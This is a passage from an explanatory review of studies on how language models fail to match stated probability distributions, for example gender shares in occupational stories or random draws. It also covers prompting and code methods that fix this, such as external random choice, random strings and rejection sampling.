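Real shares were much harder to match than an equal split. In the US data, supervised fine-tuning was no better than leaving the models alone (an average error of 0.20 against 0.18), and in Qwen2.5-7B it nearly doubled the error, from 0.130 to 0.247. The fine-tuned Qwen model made 2% of the software developers women, a smaller share than the unmodified model did. Jiang and colleagues don't offer an explanation. One possible reason is that the model has to learn a different share for each occupation, from 100 examples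 apiece, whereas an equal split is the same for every occupation.

The equal split also carried over to new occupations. After training on the UK list, the models scored between 0.085 and 0.189 on the US list, compared with 0.27 to 0.36 for the unmodified models.

### Stories

Because people are more likely to ask a model for a story than for the gender of a carpenter, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts such as "Write a short story about a day in the life of a [occupation]". They left out race, which they considered inappropriate for this task. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, classified the gender or sentiment in each story. The next table again averages the errors over the four models, with the two countries combined.

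| Method | Gender, real shares | Gender, equal shares | Sentiment, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Explicit prompt | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Implicit prompt | 0.39 | not tested | not tested |
| DPO | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Jiang and colleagues' own method | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Hardly anything changed the gender split among the characters. The average error from equal shares was 0.34, equivalent to an 84/16 split, and no form of training changed it by more than 0.02. Jiang and colleagues' own method, which worked well on the short question, barely changed the gender split and helped only with sentiment. They suggest that the model's existing associations between gender and occupation become harder to override in longer texts.

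DPO never changed any model's gender error by more than 0.05, and on equal shares it lowered the error slightly in seven of eight cases. So DPO with balanced pairs doesn't always collapse completely the way it did on the short question.

Most errors changed little, but the implicit prompt, which told the models to follow real-world statistics, raised the gender error in all eight cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the error for the UK rose from 0.28 to 0.46. The explicit prompt looks better here than it did on the short question, where the same kind of instruction had pushed three models to near-total collapse on sentiment. Here it lowered the average error in three of the four models and the sentiment error in all four.

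The flat results for training are hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues are unclear about what they trained on. They say they built preference data for both short answers and stories, which suggests that they trained separate models on stories. But they also describe the story test as a check on whether the trained distribution "persists" in open-ended writing, which suggests that they reused the models trained on short answers. If they trained on stories with the right gender frequencies, the training had almost no effect, which would be surprising for supervised fine-tuning and might mean that the training was too light. If they reused the short-answer models, the effect of training didn't transfer to stories.

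Jiang and colleagues report no check of the judge against human readers, and they state in their checklist that they used no human annotators. Results from Gadhia and colleagues give an idea of how large the judge's errors might be, although they used a different and older model, Flan-T5-XL. They had it label the gender in 9,600 stories whose prompts had specified it. The label matched the prompt in 90.5% of the stories, was the opposite gender in 5.5%, and was missing in the rest. Some of these mismatches may come from the model that wrote the stories rather than from the labeling.

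If a judge mislabels women and men at the same rate e, the measured distance from 50/50 is the true distance multiplied by 1 − 2e. At the rate Gadhia and colleagues found, a true distance of 0.35 would be measured as 0.31. Most of the differences between DPO and the unmodified models are no larger than this 0.04 gap, so they mean little. But the shrinkage affects every method about equally, and it couldn't make a method that had brought the stories to 50/50 look like it had failed.

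In an independent study, *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in unmodified models. They sent each of ten models the same prompt for a story opening in 75 separate sessions per occupation, for 106 occupations. They inferred gender from the main character's name and checked 3,000 labels by hand, of which 98.77% were right. In every model, the median share of male characters across occupations was below 20%. Against an equal target, an occupation at 20% has an MAE of 0.30, close to what Jiang and colleagues measured with paraphrases and an unchecked judge.

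The direction of the gender imbalance differs between studies. Chen and colleagues found too many women compared with US labour statistics, by an average of 20 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B, which is related to one of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested. Gadhia and colleagues also found too many women in OLMo 3 for all but the most male-dominated occupations. On the short question, Jiang and colleagues report the opposite for software developers, with 8% women instead of 21%. This is only one example, but a correction that suits the short question may well push the stories further from their target.

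Other evidence also suggests that short questions are a poor guide to longer texts. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short tests, such as which gendered word a model puts after "accountant is", with bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for learners of English. One of its measures, the gap between the male and female shares, is exactly twice the MAE from an equal split.

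Among three sizes of Llama 2, an older Meta model, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests. On the longer texts, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from picking a size at random. Three sizes of one model is a small sample, and in the version published in 2025, Lum and colleagues conclude more cautiously that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard bias tests as a stand-in for bias in real use. Still, anyone who wants to control the characters in a model's stories should test the model on stories.

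## Why does a model that can state the target fail to sample from it?

Jiang and colleagues found that four models with at most 8 billion parameters had trouble matching stated targets. In 2026, several research groups tested whether much larger models had the same trouble by asking them for one draw at a time from a stated distribution. Most of these models also missed the target by a wide margin, and many gave nearly the same answer in every call. Yet several of them can write the target down correctly when asked for the distribution itself. The failure comes mostly from the probabilities that the network computes before the program draws anything.

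### The failure in larger models

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 11 models and 15 textbook distributions. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the distributions ranged from a coin with a 70% chance of success to bell curves and more exotic shapes. For each model and distribution, they made 1,000 separate calls at temperature 1, asking for one random number each time. They then used a statistical test to check whether the 1,000 numbers could plausibly have come from the target. Ten of the models failed on all 15 distributions, and the other, Meta's Llama-4 Scout, passed only on the 70% coin.

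The pass rates make the failure look somewhat worse than it is. With 1,000 draws, the test rejects a coin that is off by about four percentage points, so when the target is 70%, a model that gave 75% successes would fail along with one that gave 100%. The sizes of the errors are more informative. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed the 70% target by 0.12 and Kimi-K2 missed it by 0.18. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, missed it by 0.32. These five most likely returned a success every time, which would account for 0.30 of the error. The other 0.02 probably arises because Zhao and colleagues measured the distance to a random reference sample.

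Models also make these errors in ordinary text. When Zhao and colleagues asked for multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, GPT-4o put 46.8% of the correct answers at B and 5.5% at D. In the task about people in coats, the prompt listed the census shares to two decimal places and asked for one description per call. The table shows some of the results from 1,000 calls per model, with the standard deviation of the heights in the last column.

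| Model | Men (%) | Hispanic (%) | Asian (%) | Green coats (%) | Spread of heights (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 54 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.4 | 6.0 | 28.5 | 28 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.3 | 27.1 | 4.9 | 28 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.7 | 6.5 | 17.0 | 96 | 0.9 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.7 | 55 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.3 | 10.3 | 29.1 | 29 | 3.9 |

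The prompt contained a worked example about a Hispanic woman in a blue coat, which may have pushed some models towards women and Hispanic people. That could explain part of Llama-4's result but hardly GPT-4o's, since GPT-4o never described a Hispanic person. The skew also persisted in four of the five models that Zhao and colleagues asked for gender alone. Llama-4 produced no men in 1,000 calls, and three others produced between 0.2% and 3.1% men. DeepSeek produced 51.9% men, the only pass in 20 tests of single attributes.

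In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in models that reason at length before they answer. They sent 1,024 separate calls per target to Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. All four clearly failed to sample uniformly from ten digits, uniformly between 0 and 1, or from the standard normal distribution.

They also worked out what such a failure could cost. In their example, a model guards four servers and picks one to inspect on each request. The prompt says that every server should have an equal chance, so that an attacker who watches the pattern can't exploit it. Such an attacker goes for the server with the lowest inspection share and succeeds with probability

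1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D).

If a model inspects one of four servers per call and chooses each equally often, an attacker who targets the least-inspected server succeeds 75% of the time, the lowest rate possible. Gu and colleagues calculated this rate from the models' choices and got 96.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server B or C in 99.7% of calls, which left A and D almost unguarded.

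### One answer in place of a mixture

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for one draw from a distribution with 70% A and 30% B, and got A every time. When they swapped the labels, so that B had 70%, they got B all 200 times. So the stated shares affected the output only by determining which single answer the model gave.

Another of their targets was half 1s and half 5s, but GPT-4o returned 1 in every call. Every output met the pointwise requirement of being a 1 or a 5, which each output can meet by itself. But the outputs together missed the distributional requirement, an even split, by as much as is possible using only 1s and 5s.

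When the target gives every option the same probability, the option a model picks most often can depend on irrelevant details, such as the order in which the options are listed. Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire" with equal probability, and it chose "up" most often. After they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it chose "left" and "right" most often.

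Stating a target can strengthen the collapse. With no stated distribution, GPT-4o's score for A was 6.5 above its score for B, which gives odds of about 665 to one in favor of A. With the 70/30 instruction, the gap grew to 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to one. Something similar may explain the higher errors that Jiang and colleagues saw when they wrote targets into the prompt. However, Jang and colleagues report this comparison for only two targets, both in GPT-4o.

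They also tested two of the models that Jiang and colleagues used. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same side of a fair coin every time. Llama-3.1-8B's total variation distance (TV) from the target was within 0.02 for a 70/30 split but 0.41 for the fair coin, so its success at 70/30 looks like luck.

The next table gives the TV that Jang and colleagues measured for larger models, with 200 calls per target. The last column also includes two less regular distributions over five options. A perfect sampler would have a TV of about 0.03 on the coin.

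| Model | Fair coin | 70/30 | 1 to 5, equal shares | Mean of five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

GPT-5.4 is less collapsed than the others. In 200 calls for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it produced 59 different numbers, and the most common, 73, made up 11% of the answers. Uniform sampling would produce about 87. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls.

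Not every large model returns one answer, but recent models have not all solved the problem. The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the latter did very badly in the server game. Zhao and colleagues tested an earlier generation, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of these numbers should be applied to later models without a new test.

### Stating the distribution is a different task

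If the models fail because they misunderstand the request, a better explanation should help. Jang and colleagues tried the plain request and seven variations on GPT-4o, all asking for one draw per call. The table shows the mean TV over the five targets.

| What the prompt adds | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain request) | 0.52 |
| The frequencies the model gave before, and the target | 0.47 |
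| An apology for unclear instructions, and the target | 0.48 |
| The same frequencies, described as another assistant's behaviour | 0.50 |
| A warning about collapse and an instruction to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Twenty example draws in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Instructions to reason silently through a draw | 0.43 |
| A step-by-step sampling algorithm | 0.48 |

Only two of the 40 combinations of prompt and target had a TV below 0.20: silent reasoning on the fair coin (0.11) and the warning about collapse on the 70/30 target (0.125). But the warning raised TV on both irregular five-option targets, in one case from 0.60 to 0.78, so testing it only on the 70/30 target would have been misleading.

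Jang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to write out the distribution as probabilities, and used a random-number generator to make 200 draws from them. The mean TV fell to 0.03, which is no higher than a perfect sampler would produce with 200 draws, so the written probabilities were probably exactly right.

To state the target, GPT-4o only had to copy it from the prompt. The contrast between stating the target and failing to sample from it therefore shows that GPT-4o can read the target, but it doesn't show that a model contains any information about a distribution that nobody has stated.

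Their survey experiment is better evidence for that. It used 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and the prompts did not include the real results. In one version, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 invented people, and Jang and colleagues pooled the answers. The TV between the pooled answers and the real results was 0.46. In the other version, GPT-4o estimated in a single call how the whole population would answer, and the TV was 0.22. These estimates were far from perfect, but much closer to the real results than the pooled answers were.

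Several checks support this reading:

- **Repetition.** Jang and colleagues took 100 pairs of a person and a question and repeated each one 50 times. In 57 of the pairs, the answer never changed. A real individual might well be that consistent, but each description listed only six characteristics, such as age, education and party, and real people who share those six characteristics often disagree.
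- **Choice of people.** Drawing the descriptions from the people who had answered each question didn't help. The TV was 0.48.
- **Missing knowledge.** On the 25 questions where GPT-4o described the population worst, pooling simulated people was still worse, at 0.49 against 0.34.

A small model may also name a distribution correctly but write out the wrong probabilities. Arabi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, on distributions such as the binomial and the Poisson. For five of six families, it correctly named the family and its parameters for at least 90% of the targets. When they asked it to list outcomes with probabilities for a separate set of distributions, the median TV was 0.71, about as bad as for its draws. Many of these targets require calculation, whereas GPT-4o could copy 70 and 30 from the prompt.

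Stating the distribution is much easier than sampling from it because a request to state it has one right answer, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on writing "0.7" does well in every call. The same concentration of probability is a failure when the model is asked for a draw, which has no single right answer. Jang and colleagues treat this difference in difficulty as part of their finding, since a simulated survey depends on sampling.

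### The error comes before the draw

The program that runs a language model uses a working random-number generator to draw every token. For a one-token answer, the network therefore only has to give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. Jang and colleagues write, "The failure is calibration, not randomness". This is more accurate than Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that current models lack "a functional internal sampler", which comes close to saying that language models can't be random.

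Arabi and colleagues show this most directly, because they computed the model's output probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. When they described a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Across 27 targets with at most 12 outcomes, the median total variation distance between the model's output distribution and the target was 0.37. This error can't come from bad luck or too few calls, because no samples were drawn.

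The coin also shows that a model's answers can vary too much as well as too little. A correct sampler would answer "tails" 199 times in 200. The model's answers are far more varied than that, so a method that only increased diversity would not correct them.

Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on models that normally reason before answering. They turned the reasoning off, asked for a digit drawn uniformly from 0 to 9, and read the probabilities of the first token. OLMo 3 7B Think put 69% on the digit 3, while the base model put between 6% and 14% on each digit. This suggests that later training causes much of the skew.

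This measurement would reveal less with reasoning switched on. The model writes a long passage before the answer, and that passage may already determine the digit. The probabilities at the answer step would then put nearly all their weight on one digit in each call, even if the digit differed between calls. When a model reasons first, much of the randomness in its answer comes from the wording of the reasoning.

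### What temperature can and cannot repair

Since the program draws from the network's probabilities, changing the temperature seems like an obvious remedy. For two answers, the temperature that would produce a target ratio is

T = gap between the scores ÷ ln(target share of the first ÷ target share of the second).

Jang and colleagues measured GPT-4o's gaps for four targets, and the formula gives a different temperature for each. Where the formula has a solution, the temperature is well above the interface's limit of 2.

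| Target | Gap between the top two scores | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 14.75 | about 17 |
| 50/30/20 | 3.75 | about 7 |
| 40/30/15/10/5 | over 16 | over 55 |
| 50/50 between 1 and 5 | 9.21 | none |

The last row has no solution because an equal split needs a gap of zero, and dividing 9.21 by any temperature, however large, leaves a gap above zero. With more than two options, a single temperature also has to produce several correct ratios at once, which is possible only if the scores already have the right relative spacing.

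Very high temperatures also make irrelevant tokens too likely. Suppose that 100,000 other tokens in the vocabulary each score 40 below the best answer. At temperature 1, their combined probability is negligible. At temperature 17, each has e^(−40/17), or about a tenth, of the best answer's weight. Together they outweigh it by more than 9,000 to one, so nearly every output would be nonsense.

Raising the temperature reduced the error in some models but did not eliminate it. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 2, then as high as 10. The frequencies moved somewhat closer to the target but failed the tests at every setting, and the parser couldn't read a growing share of the answers. Zhao and colleagues found that raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.2 reduced its error on the 70% coin from 0.31 to 0.21, while the error of Google's Gemma-3 stayed at 0.32 from temperature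 0.2 to 1.2.

In a stricter test of temperature, Arabi and colleagues picked the best temperature separately for each of 100 targets, using knowledge of the right answer that a real user would rarely have. This lowered the median excess TV (the TV beyond that of a perfect sampler) from 0.589 to 0.478, a reduction of only 19%. They also tried discarding all invalid outcomes and rescaling the rest, and the error stayed about the same, at 0.600.

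For the coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, the model assigns heads a higher probability than tails. Even an infinite temperature would lower the probability of heads only to 50%, a hundred times the target.

### Why step-by-step reasoning does not supply the randomness

A program can draw from a 70/30 distribution by taking a random number between 0 and 1 and returning A if the number is below 0.7 and B otherwise. The step-by-step prompt from Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to do this by writing down the cumulative shares, choosing a random number u and giving the option whose range contained u. The mean TV was 0.48, hardly better than the 0.52 for a plain request.

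They then extracted u from 1,000 responses, 200 for each target. For the 70/30 target, u averaged 0.46 and always lay between 0.23 and 0.65. A uniform random number would have been 0.7 or more in about 60 of the 200 responses. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly every time, so all 200 answers were A, and the output was as collapsed as before.

The fair coin failed in much the same way, and its answer followed from u in 99.5% of responses. On two of the five-option targets, the final answer also often failed to match the written u. It matched in only 37.5% of responses for equal shares and 20% for one of the irregular targets, so a better random number alone would not have fixed these two targets.

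Asking the model to invent u is circular, because choosing a uniform number between 0 and 1 already requires sampling from a stated distribution. Jang and colleagues tested that step on its own. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls, and from 1 to 10 it gave 7 in 97%. When they ruled out 42, it never gave 42 but gave 37 in 52% of calls.

In one example of reasoning published by Gu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly wrote that each of ten digits should have a one-in-ten chance, then picked 7 with the comment that "the choice is random enough for this operation". In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that its random-number generator had produced a 3, although it had no such generator, and then gave 8 as its final answer. These reasoning summaries may not reflect everything that went on in the network, but they fit the frequencies, which show that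 the models favour certain numbers even when they describe the target correctly.

Leaving out the reasoning doesn't fix the problem either. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a uniform random number from 1 to 100 without reasoning, it answered 42 every time, so the reasoning had been adding at least some variation. They also had models make up a seed, the starting number for a random-number algorithm, and then work through the algorithm by hand, but the models kept choosing the same few seeds. When the prompt supplied a different seed for each call, the larger models carried out the algorithm for uniform numbers with over 90% accuracy, so their main failure in that case was in choosing an unpredictable seed rather than in the arithmetic.

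## Which ways of prompting do work?

Larger models can work from a seed but have trouble generating one, so a prompt is much more likely to produce the right frequencies if each call includes something unpredictable and the model only has to apply a rule to it. The methods below differ mainly in where the unpredictability comes from.

### Code that picks the attribute

The most dependable method is to make the random choice outside the model. Before each call, a short program draws "woman" or "man" with the target probabilities and writes the result into the prompt. One call might ask for a story about a nurse who is a woman, and another for a story about a nurse who is a man. Each call has a pointwise requirement, which the model can meet without information about the other calls.

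What error remains comes from calls in which the model doesn't follow the instruction. Let t be the share of calls that ask for a woman, and let c_w and c_m be the rates at which the model complies when asked for a woman and for a man. If every failure produces the other gender, then

share of women = t·c_w + (1 − t)(1 − c_m).

Suppose half of the calls ask for a woman and half for a man, and the model complies in 98% of the calls for a woman and 99% of the calls for a man. The share of women is then 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.495, half a percentage point below the 50% target.

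Failed requests distort rare values more. With the same compliance rates and a target of 1% women, the actual share is 0.0098 + 0.0099, or about 2%, because failed requests for men add about as many women as requests for women do. A developer who has measured the compliance rates can solve the formula for t. In this example the answer is zero, because failed requests for men already produce 1% women.

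The program controls only the attributes it assigns. If it assigns only gender, half of the stories may be about women, but all of those women may still be called Sarah. In Zhao and colleagues' task about people in coats, the program would have to draw the gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour for each prompt. If the target also covers combinations, such as the share of Black women, the program has to draw gender and ethnicity together from a table of combinations.

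The program can pick "woman" or "man" at random for each call, or it can set exact quotas by working through a shuffled list of 50 of each. With the compliance rates above, the number of women in 100 calls typically differs from its average by about 5 with random draws. With quotas it differs by only about 1, because the only remaining variation comes from the model's failures to follow the prompt. Quotas are therefore better for a data set of fixed size.

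However, these methods require someone to keep the list between calls. The calls are also no longer independent, so anyone who has seen the first 99 outputs can work out the last one. That is harmless in a collection of stories, but not when the model is guarding four servers, because an attacker could count inspections and wait until the next one is predictable.

### Random numbers from outside

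A program can't assign the attribute if nobody knows the options until the model has worked on the task. But it can still put a random number in the prompt and have the model convert that number into a choice.

Gu and colleagues tested this with prompts that began with a random number between 0 and 1 and then asked for a draw from a stated distribution. When the number was 0.639 and the options were seven colours, Qwen3-32B divided the range into seven equal parts, found that the number fell in the fifth, and answered with the fifth colour, purple. When the number was 0.025 and the distribution was a bell curve, it looked for the point below which 2.5% of the area under the curve lies.

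Larger models did much better. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the statistical test for ten equally likely digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the test for the bell curve. The two smallest models failed both. The four models that passed on digits all had a p-value of 0.23, most likely because they turned the same supplied random numbers into the same digits without a mistake. If so, the p-value depends only on those numbers and can't be used to learn anything more about the models.

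Many systems now let a model write and run code, so it can easily draw random samples as long as the random seed changes between calls. When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a Python environment, the models wrote sensible code that called Python's random-number function. The results were nearly the same in every call, apparently because the environment always started from the same seed.

Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped. Gemini 3 Pro reliably wrote the necessary line, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left it out, and calls made almost simultaneously could still get related numbers. Gu and colleagues suggest a random-number tool that keeps its state between calls instead of starting afresh each time. This engineering fault is easy to fix, but a developer who looks at one call at a time won't notice it.

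### Many draws in one response

If a model's earlier draws are in its context, it can correct for them. Zhao and colleagues had their 11 models generate 1,000 draws in a single response for each of the 15 distributions they had tested with separate calls. The median model passed on one distribution, and the best, GPT-4o, passed on six. With separate calls, the 11 models had one pass in total. GPT-4o's error on the coin with a 70% chance of success fell from 0.31 to less than 0.001.

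With DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, the error fell as lists grew to about 1,000 items, then rose as they grew longer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects: the model can use the visible history to make corrections, but small deviations build up over a long text.

A list can have the right totals and still imitate random draws poorly. Gu and colleagues found lists of digits that repeated the same sequence every ten items. They also made separate calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro. When each prompt included all the earlier draws, the shares of the ten digits were reasonably accurate, but the model avoided digits it had used recently. When the prompt included only the latest draw, the output alternated between 7 and the digits 1 and 2.

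The first item in a list is much like a single draw, because the model has no earlier items to balance it against. Gu and colleagues ran the list prompt many times and found that the first and second items did not follow the target distribution across runs. If a product asks for ten stories and shows the user only the first, the user doesn't benefit from the balance across the list.

A program can get around this by picking an item from the list at random. Each answer's chance of being picked then equals its share of the list, whatever the order. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a list of example draws and measured a mean TV of 0.03 over their five targets, against 0.52 for single draws. Each target had at most five options, so the task was far easier than generating 1,000 numbers from a bell curve.

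### A random string written by the model

The methods described so far need either a program outside the model or a shared response. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) presents a method that needs neither. The prompt tells the model to write a random string of characters and then use the whole string to make its choice.

The prompt doesn't specify how to turn the string into an answer. Misaki and Akiba sorted the responses by method and found mostly two. The simpler one adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after division. For example, with a target of 70% A and 30% B and the very short string "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If remainders from 0 to 6 mean A and those from 7 to 9 mean B, the answer is A. The other method multiplies each code by a power of some fixed number before adding,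 so the order of the characters also matters. The model used this method more often for skewed targets.

This looks like the step-by-step algorithm that failed in GPT-4o, where the model had to invent a number between 0 and 1, but a sum combines many small draws whose biases largely cancel. If each character's code is odd 80% of the time and the characters are independent, the chance that the sum of ten codes is odd differs from 50% by only ½ × 0.6¹⁰, or 0.3 percentage points. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this for any number of options. The characters a model writes are not really independent, and Misaki and Akiba prove a similar bound for dependent characters only when the scrambling rule is chosen at random.

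The tests used 100 calls per target, repeated ten times. The plain prompt also asked the model to think carefully before answering, so the comparison isolates the effect of the string. The table shows the mean TV for a 70/30 coin and for nine options with target probabilities of 36% for one and 8% for each of the others.

| Model | 70/30, plain | 70/30, with string | Nine options, plain | Nine options, with string |
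|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| o4-mini | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Perfect sampler | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning, come about as close to the target distribution as a perfect sampler would. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, seven reworded prompts barely changed GPT-4o's error, but here its error on the 70/30 coin falls by nearly two thirds. These results are the strongest evidence that a prompt alone can bring a model near a stated target.

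The length of the string matters. With strings of 8 characters, DeepSeek-R1 had a TV of 0.45 on the nine options, no better than without a string. With about 24 characters the TV was 0.14, and with more than 100 it rose to 0.26, which Misaki and Akiba attribute to errors in the longer arithmetic. The effect of length probably explains why Gu and colleagues did not succeed with seeds that the model made up, since a short, familiar number varies little from call to call.

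The strings are far from random. QwQ-32B began 947 of 1,000 strings with the digit 7. That does no harm if the model uses the whole string, but in 50 responses to the fair coin it used only the first character. In 45 of those, the first character was a 7, and the model answered tails 43 times and heads twice. The randomness still comes from the program that draws the tokens, so at temperature 0, separate calls with the same prompt would produce the same string and the same answer.

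Small models often can't do the arithmetic. On a fair coin, the string made Qwen3-1.7B's error about five times as large (by a measure other than TV), and Qwen3-4B also got worse. Small models with extra training in reasoning improved on most targets. Jiang and colleagues tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and no such training. Nobody has tried the method on their data, but it might well have failed in the smaller models.

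Continuous targets are harder too. For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the largest gap between DeepSeek-R1's observed cumulative share and the target fell only from 0.22 to 0.19. A perfect sampler would have a gap of about 0.09 with 100 draws.

Misaki and Akiba also had DeepSeek-R1 play rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns, in matches of 100 games. The programs saw all earlier moves, while the model saw none. With the string, the model's average score stayed near zero, the expected score for truly random play against any opponent. It scored lower with a prompt that only asked for a random strategy.

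For open-ended requests, the string raised the average number of clearly different responses, out of eight to the same request, from 4.7 to 6.2, compared with 5.6 for a higher temperature. This test measured variety without a target distribution, so it doesn't show whether the string could produce a set of stories in which 60% of the characters are women. A developer could ask the model to use the string to choose the character's gender before writing the story. The model would then make a random choice between two options and follow an ordinary instruction.

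### Accepting and rejecting proposals

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) uses an older technique called rejection sampling. A program flips a fair coin and shows the model the result and the target. The model then accepts or rejects the result. After a rejection, the program flips again, and only accepted results count.

For a target with probability p of heads, the correct chance of accepting a result x is

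A(x) = P(x) / (M·Q(x)),

where P is the target, Q is the fair coin, and M is the largest value that P(x)/Q(x) takes. For a 70/30 target, M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The model should then accept every head and about 43% of the tails. Out of 100 flips, it keeps 50 heads and about 21 tails, and 50 out of 71 is 70%.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 targets, from 0% to 100%, with 100 accepted results for each. When they asked Llama-3.1-70B for single draws, the average error was 0.20 per target. Rejection sampling reduced it to 0.06. A perfect sampler would average about 0.03, so rejection sampling removed roughly four fifths of the avoidable error. The other three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, started with similar errors, and in most cases rejection sampling cut them by more than half.

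This works even though accepting 43% of the tails is itself a draw from a stated distribution, which models do badly. One reason is that the model should accept every head, and models handle rules without exceptions well. The other is that errors in accepting tails have a smaller effect on the final share of heads. If the model accepts 53% of the tails instead of 43%, the share of heads drops from 70% to 65%, so a ten-point error in accepting tails changes the result by only about five points.

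Xiao and colleagues tested whether the wording of the prompt was responsible for the improvement. They removed the coin by always proposing heads, so the model's decision to accept was the only source of variation. The summed error was 11.9, better than the 19.8 of a plain request but much worse than the full method. When they also told the model to calculate the acceptance probability correctly, the sum rose to 18.5, while the full method with the same instruction stayed at 7.4. So the wording helps inconsistently, and the reliable part of the gain comes from the procedure.

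The practical objection is that a program that can flip a fair coin can flip a 70/30 coin just as easily. At a target of 50/50, the model only has to accept every flip, so the program alone produces the distribution. Xiao and colleagues agree that an external sampler is better when one is available. They see a possible use for targets that people can describe only in words, with no formula for a program to sample from, but they didn't test that. The gain also shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. For counts of heads in five flips, the average error over 11 targets fell from 0.37 to 0.25.

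### Drawing from a distribution that the model writes down

A user can also ask the model for several responses with a probability for each, and have a program draw one. Zhang and colleagues proposed such a prompt in 2025 and called it Verbalized Sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, and then drawing one according to those probabilities.

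This method matches a target only if the model writes the right probabilities. GPT-4o did, at least for the simple targets that Jang and colleagues put in the prompt, but Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly didn't. Arabi and colleagues tried the method with Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 targets from distribution families such as the maximum of several dice, and the median excess TV fell only from 0.589 to 0.518.

Jang and colleagues also tested the method on three open models, using 24 survey questions with two to four options and no real results in the prompt to copy. In all three models, written distributions were closer to the real results than pooled single answers were, with a TV of 0.18 against 0.25, 0.20 against 0.30 and 0.20 against 0.36. So the method doesn't require a model as large as GPT-4o, but it can't be more accurate than the model's own estimate. Users can at least read the written probabilities before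 relying on them, whereas the frequencies behind single draws are hidden.

For open-ended requests such as jokes, the probabilities have no correct values to match. The benefit is variety, which seems to come mostly from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request to list all answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers and the original prompt covered 78%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

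Asking the model to state probabilities works well with having code pick the attributes. Suppose a user wants the gender split of nurses in 100 stories to match Britain's but doesn't know the figures. The user can ask the model once for the percentage of women, check it against official statistics, and have a program assign the genders. This replaces the implicit instruction, which raised the error in every case Jiang and colleagues tried.

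### Changing the wording between calls

Some simulations need each person's reply rather than a population estimate, so Jang and colleagues also looked for a method that keeps one answer per simulated person. Their method randomly varies the prompt between calls, using 36 combinations of four answer orders, three question phrasings and three positions for the description of the person. The number of calls stays the same.

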